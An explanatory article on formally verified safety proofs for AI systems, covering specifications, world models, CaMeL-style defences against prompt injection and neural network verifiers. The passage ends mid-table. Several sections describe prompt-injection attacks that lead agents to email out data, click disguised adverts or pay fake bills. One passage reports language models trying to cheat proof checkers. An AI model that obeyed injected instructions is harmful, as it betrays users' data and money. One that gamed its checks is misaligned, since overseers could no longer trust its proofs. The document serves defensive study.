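# Formally Verified Safety Proofs for AI Systems: From Mathematical Model to Deployed Code

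## What a safety proof says and what it takes for granted

A safety proof for an AI system is a mathematical argument that a model of the system has a stated property, for instance that a network never gives a certain kind of advice. It is a form of formal verification, the branch of computer science that deals with proving that a program or circuit behaves as its designers described. Engineers used formal verification on ordinary software long before they tried it on neural networks. Two well-known results are seL4, the verified core of an operating system, and CompCert, a verified compiler. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan of a research programme at ARIA (Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency), that seL4 and other verified components on real machines, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attack by testers.

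Proofs are attractive for AI because they can cover infinitely many inputs at once, while a tester can try only finitely many. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first version of the same plan, pointed out that a test that finds a problem is good evidence of a problem, but a test that finds none is weak evidence of safety, because users will try prompts that the testers did not. However, a proof is about a mathematical object, and it applies to the program running in a cockpit or data centre only to the extent that a list of assumptions holds. Here and below, an assumption is a statement that the proof uses but does not prove.

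### The basic terms, with a small example

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking such a list takes no judgement, so a computer can do it. A proof that passes is called machine-checked. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel does the checking.

The specification is the mathematical statement of the property to be proved, and it can be very short. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how a team at the Lean FRO used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. A program that merely copied its input would also meet that specification, so the specification captures only part of what users want from zlib.

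Now take an invented network that advises a pilot to turn left. It receives the distance *d* to another aircraft, in kilometres, and the bearing *b* of that aircraft, which runs from −1 (directly left) through 0 (straight ahead) to 1 (directly right). It computes

*h*₁ = max(0, 3 − *d* + *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *d* + *b* − 2)

*s* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂

and the display shows "turn left" when the score *s* exceeds 0.5. The constants in these formulas play the part of the weights, the numbers that training sets. The designers want the advice to appear whenever another aircraft is near and on the right. They write: for all *d* from 0 to 2 and all *b* from 0 to 1, *s* > 0.5.

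The proof is short. In that region 3 − *d* + *b* is at least 3 − 2 + 0 = 1, so *h*₁ is at least 1. The quantity *d* + *b* − 2 is at most 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so *h*₂ is at most 1. So *s* is at least 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which is more than 0.5. The margin, which is the distance between the proved bound and the value at which the property would fail, is 0.5. No number of test flights could prove this bound, because there would always be untested positions between the tested ones.

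A verifier is a program that tries to produce such an argument automatically. It is sound if it never declares a false property true, but a sound verifier may still fail to prove a true one. In this example, the lowest score in the region is 2, at *d* = 2 and *b* = 0. The calculation above gives a lower bound of only 1 because it combines the worst value of *h*₁ with the worst value of *h*₂, although no single position of the other aircraft produces both. If the display required a score above 1.5, the property would be true, but this method could not prove it.

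So far the specification restricts only the network's output, but pilots care whether the two aircraft always stay at least, say, 150 metres apart. Stating that requirement, let alone proving it, takes a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Here it would include how sharply the aircraft turns, how soon the pilot obeys and what the other aircraft may do meanwhile. In Dalrymple's plan, too, a specification about inputs and outputs can express resistance to manipulated inputs, but expressing physical safety requires a model of the environment.

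The last term is the trusted base, the software and hardware that must work correctly for the proof to count and that nobody has proved correct. For the turn adviser it might include the proof checker, the script that copied the weights into the formulas, the compiler and the processor.

### The chain from intention to world

Five things connect what people want to what happens in the air, and each has to match the next: a specification, a mathematical model, a file of trained weights, a program and a machine.

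| Link | What has to be true | How the turn adviser could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to specification | The formula expresses what people want | The other aircraft is crossing from right to left, and the safer turn is to the right, behind it |
| Specification to mathematical model | The model satisfies the formula | The score drops below 0.5 somewhere in the region |
| Mathematical model to trained weights | The model contains the weights that training produced | Engineers retrain the network and keep the old proof |
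| Trained weights to program | The program computes the function that the weights define | The program reads nautical miles as kilometres |
| Program to machine | Compiler and processor carry out the program as written | A memory fault changes one weight |
| Machine to world | Sensors, pilot and aircraft behave as the world model describes | The radar reports a position that is ten seconds old |

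The short proof above settles only the second row. It applies to the theoretical network, which is the function on real numbers computed without rounding. The aircraft runs the deployed network, which is the same network as computed by a particular program on particular hardware, where each operation may round its result. A claim that a verifier is sound is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which network it covers.

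Engineers can extend a proof to more links. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a machine-checked proof about the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the team worked on the compiled binary instead of the source code, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. The team and its AI agents first described in Lean how the instructions, registers and memory of an Arm processor work and how Linux runs a process. They then produced about 1.2 million lines on the cryptography and 5.3 million lines to show that the binary's instructions match. The result therefore holds only if the real processor and Linux behave as described. Tom's Hardware took the work to mean that Signal is safe, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled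 Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole of Signal's library.

Computer scientists argued decades ago over what a proof about a program can establish. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, held that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it and use it. Nobody would do this for the long, dull proofs that programs need, they argued, so verification could not earn the same trust. James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, argued that one can prove things about an algorithm or an abstract machine, but a physical machine is a causal system, and only experience can show how it will behave. Machine checking has much weakened the 1979 argument, since a proof checker's kernel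 checks every line, though people still have to read the specification and the definitions it depends on. Fetzer's point stands, and a defender of verification can accept it. A proof about a deployed AI system shows that the system has a property if certain assumptions hold, and evidence for those assumptions has to come from outside the proof.

### How well supported an assumption must be

In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, proposed a standard for that support for AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. She required each mathematical assumption in the argument for such a system's safety to have either a proof or evidence comparable to that behind the main conjectures of complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. These conjectures are unproved, but people use them as assumptions because of the evidence for them. She argued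 that people may get only one attempt, with no chance to learn from failures, and that without a theory it is hard to know whether a finding about today's systems will carry over to stronger ones.

Some of the argument's parameters depend on human beings and the physical universe, and Kosoy thought these were very hard to derive from first principles. She proposed estimating them from the evolution of intelligence, studies of human brains, experiments with weak AI, and physics. She wanted the design to remain highly reliable under cautious error margins on those estimates. In the cockpit, the pilot's reaction time is such a parameter. Engineers would measure it, then prove the property for a delay well above the longest they had measured.

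Kosoy also allowed heuristics, unproven methods that work in practice, provided that their failure could make the AI less capable but could not break any assumption of the safety argument. She wanted tests too, as a last defence against errors in the analysis.

Kosoy returned to the matter in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) with a comparison from computer security. A protocol can be provably secure and still fail to protect a user whose password is a birthday. Similarly, she wrote, a proof that an AI design is aligned (that it pursues the goals its makers intended) would reduce the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions, but it would not bring certainty. People would also have to check very carefully that the actual implementation satisfies those assumptions. She considered this far better than a series of plausible steps, any of which might be wrong or hide an unstated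 assumption.

The comparison also shows that she was asking for a lot. A cryptographer can often reduce the security of a protocol to one precisely stated problem, such as factoring large numbers, that anyone can attack and that many people have attacked for decades without success. The assumption that "the pilot obeys within five seconds" has no such record of failed attacks, and neither does an assumption about what a person's behaviour reveals about their values. For these assumptions, error margins have to provide the confidence that failed attacks provide in cryptography.

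### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives this kind of argument a general form. It calls an AI system guaranteed safe if the system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should express what risks society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to show that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, either with a full proof or with a bound on the probability of failure. The paper also allows weaker guarantees, such as an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation grows. The world model has to include all future effects of the system that matter to the specification, and where possible it should err on the side of including too many possible effects rather than too few. The completeness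 of the world model is the hardest requirement to check, because a verifier cannot detect an effect that the model leaves out.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no world model. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a faithful simplification of physical law. Level 5 again has no world model, because the specification covers every possible world. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they know well. People are harder to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must cover. For the turn adviser, this set could include every manoeuvre that the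 other pilot's aircraft can perform. A larger set makes the assumption more likely to hold but the proof harder, and if the set is too large, the safety property becomes false.

A safety guarantee can account for uncertainty about the world model. This is Dalrymple and colleagues' first answer to the objection that the world is too complex for any such model to be accurate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the turn adviser issues advice once a second for an hour, *n* is 3,600. The guarantee is then 99.6% with ε at one in a million, and about 70% with ε at one in ten thousand. Using the formula requires knowing ε, which no proof supplies.

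Their second answer is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a network may contain a model that is good enough to act on but that humans can't audit and verifiers can't use. The third answer, which is the most persuasive, is that every strategy for safe AI, including testing, depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and stating those beliefs in a world model lets others examine them. The resulting guarantee may still be too weak to be useful.

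ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use checked proofs to keep an autonomous agent within agreed limits. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18m machine-learning part because Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). By late 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was building open-source tools that let AI agents write and check proofs, and had put £22m into eight cybersecurity projects.

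Ammann argues that when AI agents search for the proofs and a small kernel checks them, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must read both closely. Both must also exist before the search can start. Writing about the companies now building AI for software verification, Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how the application should behave.

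## Choosing the property and the part of the system to prove it about

A proof covers only what its specification describes, so anyone writing one must first choose a property and the part of the system to prove it about. Most proposals for AI use one of four kinds of property.

An input-output property concerns only the network and has the form "for all *x* in *D*, *f*(*x*) ≥ 0", where *D* is a set of inputs and *f* is a quantity calculated from the network's output. The proof about the turn adviser established a property of this form, with *D* as the set of positions near and to the right and *f* as *s* − 1. This property does not cover positions outside *D* or what the two aircraft do after the advice appears.

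To cover the flight itself, engineers can prove a closed-loop property, which concerns a controller together with its physical surroundings. Let *x*ₜ be the state at time *t*, here the positions and speeds of both aircraft. The world model gives the next state as *x*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *w*ₜ), where *u*ₜ is the controller's output and *w*ₜ represents what the designers cannot control, such as the wind and the other pilot's actions. The property is that, from every permitted starting state and for all *w*ₜ in a set *W*, the state never enters a set *U* of unsafe states, such as those with less than 150 metres between the aircraft. The proof no longer applies if the real aircraft departs from *F* or the real values of *w*ₜ fall outside *W*, so engineers have to check these assumptions by experiment. The property also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft reaches its destination, since an aircraft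 that circles forever at a safe distance from the other satisfies it.

With a language model, designers can leave the network out of the specification and prove a property of the ordinary software around it. An information-flow property restricts which data may reach which tool. It holds if, whatever text the model produces, every resulting tool call *c* satisfies a rule *P*(*c*). *P* might require that no account number taken from an incoming email reaches the tool that sends money, though a payment that satisfies this rule may still be a mistake.

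A learning bound limits the regret of an agent whose behaviour is still changing. Regret is how much less the agent achieves than it would have if it had known its environment from the start. Under the bound, regret after *T* steps is at most *r*(*T*) for every environment *μ* in a class *M*. Suppose a turn adviser learns while in use, each badly handled encounter adds 1 to its regret, and the bound is 50 over 10,000 encounters. The adviser may then handle 50 encounters badly, and one of them could be a collision.

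| Property | What the proof is about | Shortest form | Does retraining void the proof? | What it does not imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output | The network | *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 for all *x* in *D* | Yes | Safety of what happens next |
| Closed-loop | Controller and surroundings | *x*ₜ never in *U*, for all *w*ₜ in *W* | Yes | Safety if the world model is wrong; usefulness |
| Information-flow | Software around the model | *P*(*c*) for every tool call *c* | No | That the model's answers are right |
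| Learning bound | The learning algorithm | Regret at most *r*(*T*) for all *μ* in *M* | No, the bound covers the learning | Safety of any single action |

### CaMeL: guarding the tools instead of the model

A language-model agent is a program that lets a model call tools, such as tools for reading a mailbox and sending messages. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Developers can train models to resist these attacks, or they can filter what the models read. The software developer Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, objected that stopping 99% of attacks is not good enough in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

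In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL, which works differently. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. One model, the planner, receives only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, has a second model, the reader, extract an address from it, and sends the reminder to that address. The reader receives the email but has no tools. It can only return a value, which here must have the form of an email address. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

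Willison proposed the division between planner and reader in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that a hostile email could still make the reader return the attacker's address, so that a correct plan would send mail to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that uses the labels to allow or forbid the call. The policy for sending mail might allow the call if the recipient is trusted and otherwise require the user's approval.

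This design aims for two properties. The first is control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines for agents as keeping tool calls within a program determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Text in an email may determine which branch of that program runs, but it cannot add a branch. The second is that every tool call satisfies its policy.

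Both hold whatever the reader does. An attacker who dictated every word of the reader's output could put a false address into a variable, but the program would still have three steps, and the policy would stop a message to an untrusted address. The planner needs more trust, because the agent runs whatever program the planner writes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies switched off. Asked to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so an attacker who could edit the file could choose any of the tools. Control-flow integrity held throughout, and only a policy could have protected against such an attacker.

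*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the planner from the trusted parts of the system. The paper's system, TACIT, makes the model write its programs in a restricted form of Scala. Each confidential document sits in a container that accepts only pure functions, which cannot write a file, use the network or have any other outside effect. Before any code runs, the compiler rejects programs that would carry the contents elsewhere. Odersky and colleagues treat the cloud model as a possible attacker, but they trust the compiler, their own library, the runtime that executes the code and, optionally, a local model that processes the confidential text.

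CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but Tallam and Miller (2025) note in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a phishing message may persuade someone to paste in hostile text. They also list side channels, which reveal a secret without passing it to a forbidden tool. For example, a program that fetches a harmless page once for each unit of a secret number reveals the number to anyone who can read the page's access log. People must also write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries that users who are constantly asked for approval will agree to everything. Information-flow tracking can reduce the number of requests. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that used it needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human interventions than a basic agent that completed as many tasks.

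The further assumption that the interpreter labels everything correctly turned out to be false in places. Garby and colleagues describe a kind of leak that computer scientists have known about for decades. A program sets two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, to true. If a bank balance exceeds a threshold, the program sets *tmp* to false. If *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. Finally, it sends an email if *rich* is true. When the balance is high, the step that changes *rich* never runs, so the interpreter never labels *rich* as secret, and the email goes out, revealing that the balance exceeds the threshold. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a string made it count as trusted.

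CaMeL's guarantee rests on an argument from its design. It has no theorem that would have exposed these gaps, and its designers left formalisation to later work. Garby and colleagues built a small language, LLMbda, and gave a machine-checked proof that it satisfies noninterference. Roughly, this means that if two runs differ only in data an observer may not see, the observer has the same probability of seeing any given output in both, leaving aside whether the runs finish. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a language model writes during the run, except where a program explicitly declares some untrusted data acceptable. The proof is about the interpreter that calls the language model, so it closes the gap between mathematical model and program that CaMeL leaves open.

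### What the guarantee costs in tasks solved

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark, has 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, chat service and travel agency, and a set of injections. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in its designers' early results. Other teams later measured lower rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 tasks, or 30%. On the banking tasks, Garby and colleagues measured 37.5% with the policies on and, depending on the model, 67% to 71% with them off.

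Much of the loss in tasks solved comes from the choice of policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo. The agent solved 33.2% of the tasks under a policy that forbids any consequential call once untrusted content has entered its context, and 62.5% under one that tracks where the data came from. It solved 83.7% with only AgentDojo's built-in defence, which gives no guarantee. Garby and colleagues' agent, using GPT-5.2, solved 75% of the banking tasks with enforcement always on, but its planner may declare particular untrusted data acceptable. When they removed that permission from agents built on two other models, the share of tasks solved fell by 10 to 12 percentage points.

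A system can also check policies before the agent calls any tool. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the planner's program into a finite-state machine, and a model checker, a program that explores every possible path through that machine, tests the policies. The policies can then set requirements on whole runs, for instance that every ticket the agent opens is eventually closed, or that nobody cuts a computer off from the network without approval. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and tries again. The translation allows any number of loop iterations, including numbers that could never occur, so the checker may reject safe programs.

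The rest of CaMeL's drop in task success occurs because its planner must write the whole program before it has seen any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this without policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which suggests that better planners will reduce this loss. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a result in which CaMeL solved no tasks on another benchmark, AgentDyn. The paper's explanation, stated as a belief rather than a finding, is that CaMeL cannot handle tasks that develop beyond the first request.

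*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies blind planning to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, a setting where it seems hopeless. The planner writes a branch for every situation it can foresee. Its programs contain about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

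### Where the guarantee stops

Proving a property of each part does not prove it of the whole. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, one that reads a database and one that sends messages. They asked the orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent kept to their programs, but the orchestrator's request to the messaging agent included the summary, which contained the planted text. The messaging agent treats such requests as coming from its user, so its planner read the instruction and added a step that emailed the data out.

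They then proved that this is the normal case. In any hierarchy of two or more such agents, if some tool returns untrusted data and a user may ask for one tool's result to go into a request to another agent, then some request breaks control-flow integrity for the system, even though each agent has it individually. Their repair splits each request into two channels, one for instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output, and one for data, which the receiving planner cannot see. On their extension of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and none with the repair. These averages are poor evidence for the repair, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection. The proof is better evidence because it also covers attacks that are not in any benchmark.

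Even a single agent with control-flow integrity can take a wrong action while following a path that its own planner wrote. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent's program correctly included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement. A policy can restrict who may receive money, but it can't restrict clicks in the same way, because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning.

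None of these properties concerns whether an answer is correct. CaMeL's guarantees would hold even if the reader returned random numbers. Attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs of Garby and colleagues' agent, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No rule about where data come from can distinguish a real bill from a fake one in the same file. Similarly, Tallam and Miller point out that a summary may repeat an attacker's instruction, such as "forward this file to finance" with the attacker's address, and the person reading the summary may then follow it.

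### How a specification goes wrong

A proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. A specification can be too weak, so that a wrong system satisfies it. For example, a network whose score is always 1 satisfies the turn adviser's specification, yet it tells pilots to turn left on every flight, even when the other aircraft is on the left. A specification can also be vacuous. If an engineer swaps the limits and writes "for all *d* with *d* ≥ 2 and *d* ≤ 0", no distance meets the condition, so the statement is true of every network. Or a specification can describe a proxy, something that usually goes along with what people want. One of AgentDojo's tests for a successful attack searches the agent's output for particular text. According to Garby and colleagues, an agent that quotes a hotel review word for word can fail this test even though nobody has hijacked it. CaMeL's labels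 are also proxies, since they mark data as untrusted rather than harmful, and many of the lost tasks involve untrusted data that would have done no harm.

One way to find such errors is to write deliberately wrong implementations and try to verify them. If the constant network passes, the specification is too weak, and if every wrong network passes, it is probably vacuous. Another way is to collect known bad cases and check that the specification excludes them. *VERINA* (2025) is a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean in which an AI may have to write the specification as well as the program and proof. It includes outputs known to be wrong so that specifications can be tested against them.

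Engineers can also obtain an independent second specification, written from the same description, and try to prove that each implies the other. *VERINA* does this with a reference specification for each task and uses AI provers to attempt the proofs. A disagreement shows that at least one specification is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because two authors can share a misunderstanding. A proxy is particularly likely to go undetected, since people who all think of safety as a score above 0.5 will write the same formula and the same wrong implementations. Bad cases from outside sources, such as records of near misses, are more likely to expose it.

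Specification errors are common enough to matter when AI writes the code. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs, a task they call vericoding. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers for much of the proof, while in Lean the proof's author is expected to supply the steps. The share was 25% on the Lean tasks taken from *VERINA* and 8% on those from CLEVER, a similar benchmark of 161 tasks.

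Bursuc and colleagues then inspected five random successes for each language and source, about a hundred programs in total. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language. So about a quarter of these programs had valid proofs of something other than what was intended. Where a specification was weak, the models gave a trivial program that satisfied it. They had not cheated in these cases, but they did try to elsewhere, and automatic checks looked for known tricks, such as telling the verifier to assume a falsehood or replacing the required property with "true". On another 4,006 Lean tasks, whose weaker specifications allowed more trivial solutions, the models solved 42% instead of 27%.

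The success rates are for models from 2025 and will be out of date. On an older benchmark, which only involves proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best single model's success rate had already risen from 68% to 89% in just over a year. If the specification is weak, however, a better prover will only be quicker to find a trivial program that satisfies it.

### Are narrow properties worth proving?

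Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, generalised this worry in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He distinguished between a property, something that should always or never be true; a specification, which describes what the system does; an implementation, which does it; and reality, which is what people care about. He argued that each differs from the next and that each gap is a substantial difficulty.

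Hatfield-Dodds then discussed three hopes people have for verification. Some want to verify the network itself, but he considered even a model with a few billion parameters far beyond what the tools can handle. Others, including Dalrymple and colleagues, want to verify behaviour relative to a world model. He thought this only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model is accurate, and that time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. His example was a proposal that DNA synthesisers should prove their products safe for humans, which he thought would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A third group wants AI to write verified software that would be used instead of generally capable AI. He liked the idea of AI writing verified software but objected to using it as a substitute, because explicit programs will not match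 machine learning at what it does best, and a trivial loop turns a tool into an agent.

CaMeL's history supports his claim about the gaps. Its labels only approximate harm, its interpreter departed from the intended rules, and those rules do not cover side channels. But the gaps are much smaller for a narrow property than for "safe for humans". Garby and colleagues closed one of them with a proof, and the world model for "no account number from an email reaches the payment tool" is just a short list of tools and the sources of their data. Designers also arrive at such a property by asking what could go wrong, so asking that question does not compete with the proof. The loop does not weaken the guarantee here either, because the checks are at the tools and apply however many times the model runs.

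Hatfield-Dodds would probably accept most of this, since he called verification an important part of a portfolio and his talk criticized exaggerated claims for it. A narrow property is worth proving if breaking it would do harm by itself and if someone is likely to search for the exceptions that tests miss. Security against prompt injection meets both conditions. This doesn't answer his argument about size, because an information-flow proof works without reasoning about the weights, while a proof of an input-output property has to include them.

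## Proving a property of a trained network

Proving an input-output property requires analyzing the network's weights. Most current tools take a set of inputs, calculate layer by layer which values each unit can take, and compare the resulting range of outputs with the specification. They differ in how much information they keep from one layer to the next, which affects how tight the bounds are and how long the calculation takes. Unless stated otherwise, "sound" here means sound for the theoretical network, because rounding needs a separate argument.

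### Intervals, lines and cases

Take a network with two inputs, where *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. It has two ReLUs, which are units that output max(0, *z*) when they receive the value *z*:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5)

*y* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂

The property to prove is that *y* > −0.1 for all these inputs.

The simplest method, interval propagation, replaces every number with its lowest and highest possible values. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5 lies between 0 and 0.4. Neither range goes below zero, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the computed lower bound on the output is 2 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2. This is below −0.1, so the proof fails, although the property is true. As with the turn adviser, the bound combines worst values that cannot occur together, because the intervals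 do not record that both units depend on the same *x*₁.

A verifier can keep this information by expressing each unit as a formula in the inputs. Both ReLUs receive values of at least zero throughout the region, so both are active, meaning that they pass their values on unchanged. Hence

*y* = 2(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5) = *x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 0.5.

This is lowest at *x*₁ = 0.4 and *x*₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0. So *y* is at least 0, and the property holds with a margin of 0.1.

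Larger regions usually contain inputs for which a unit is active and others for which it outputs zero. Suppose that *x*₂ may now be anything from 0 to 0.3. The first unit is still always active, but the second receives a value *z* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5 that ranges from −0.1 to 0.4. No single linear formula describes its output, but a straight line can bound it. Between −0.1 and 0.4, max(0, *z*) never rises above the line that joins its two end points, which is 0.8*z* + 0.08. Since *y* contains −*h*₂, an upper bound on *h*₂ gives a lower bound on *y*:

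*y* ≥ 2(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 0.8(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5) − 0.08 = 1.2*x*₁ − 2.8*x*₂ + 0.32.

The lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.04, so the property still holds, with a proved margin of 0.06. Intervals would again give −0.2. When a unit's output enters with a plus sign, the verifier needs a line below max(0, *z*) instead. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 works, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses graphics processors to search for good slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method similar to the one used to train networks.

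If the specification required *y* > −0.02, the bound of −0.04 would be too loose, but the verifier could split the problem on the state of the second unit. When *z* is at least 0, the unit is active and *y* = *x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0. When *z* is at most 0, the unit outputs 0 and *y* = 2*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.2. The two cases cover every input, and both bounds exceed −0.02, so the stricter property holds.

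Branch and bound repeats this procedure. The verifier calculates a linear bound for each case, drops the cases where the bound is tight enough to prove the property, and splits the rest again. For networks with few inputs, it may be better to split the input region into smaller boxes, because more units keep a single state within each box. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as complete if it proves every true property. Linear bounds alone are sound but not complete. Given unlimited time and enough splitting, a verifier for ReLU networks can be both.

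### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

With *n* units whose state can vary, there may be 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds remove most cases early, but nobody has found a method that avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and there is strong reason to think none exists. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether any input violates a given property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete questions are the hardest of these, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in NP.

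The argument turns a logical puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every clause in a list is true. A typical clause is "*a* or not *b* or *c*". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. This clause is false only if *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0. A unit that computes ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*) outputs 1 for that choice and 0 for every other. The network has one such unit for each clause, and its first output is 1 minus the sum of the units' outputs. This first output equals 1 exactly when all the clauses are true.

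Each input should be 0 or 1, but a solver could set one to one half. A second output rules this out by summing ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) over all the variables, which is zero when every variable is 0 or 1 and positive when any lies in between. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some choice of inputs makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such inputs exist would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Edoardo Manino uses networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables, to test verifiers, because he can generate puzzles whose answers he already knows.

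Anyone can confirm a violation by running the input that causes it through the network, but in general there is no known short proof that a network has no violations, since the list of cases may be exponentially long. However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and training does not aim to produce networks that encode hard puzzles. Experiments are needed to find out how well the tools work on ordinary networks.

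### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

Katz and colleagues tried their method on networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. There are 45 of these networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft and gives a score to each of five possible advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. One property is that the network never gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

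The same questions are now part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. For each question, a tool can report that the property holds, supply a counterexample or give up. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The property holds in 139 of them and fails in 47. A counterexample here shows that a network violates a formula, which does not necessarily mean that the aircraft would collide.

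The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results on some of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Property | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved | Of these, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
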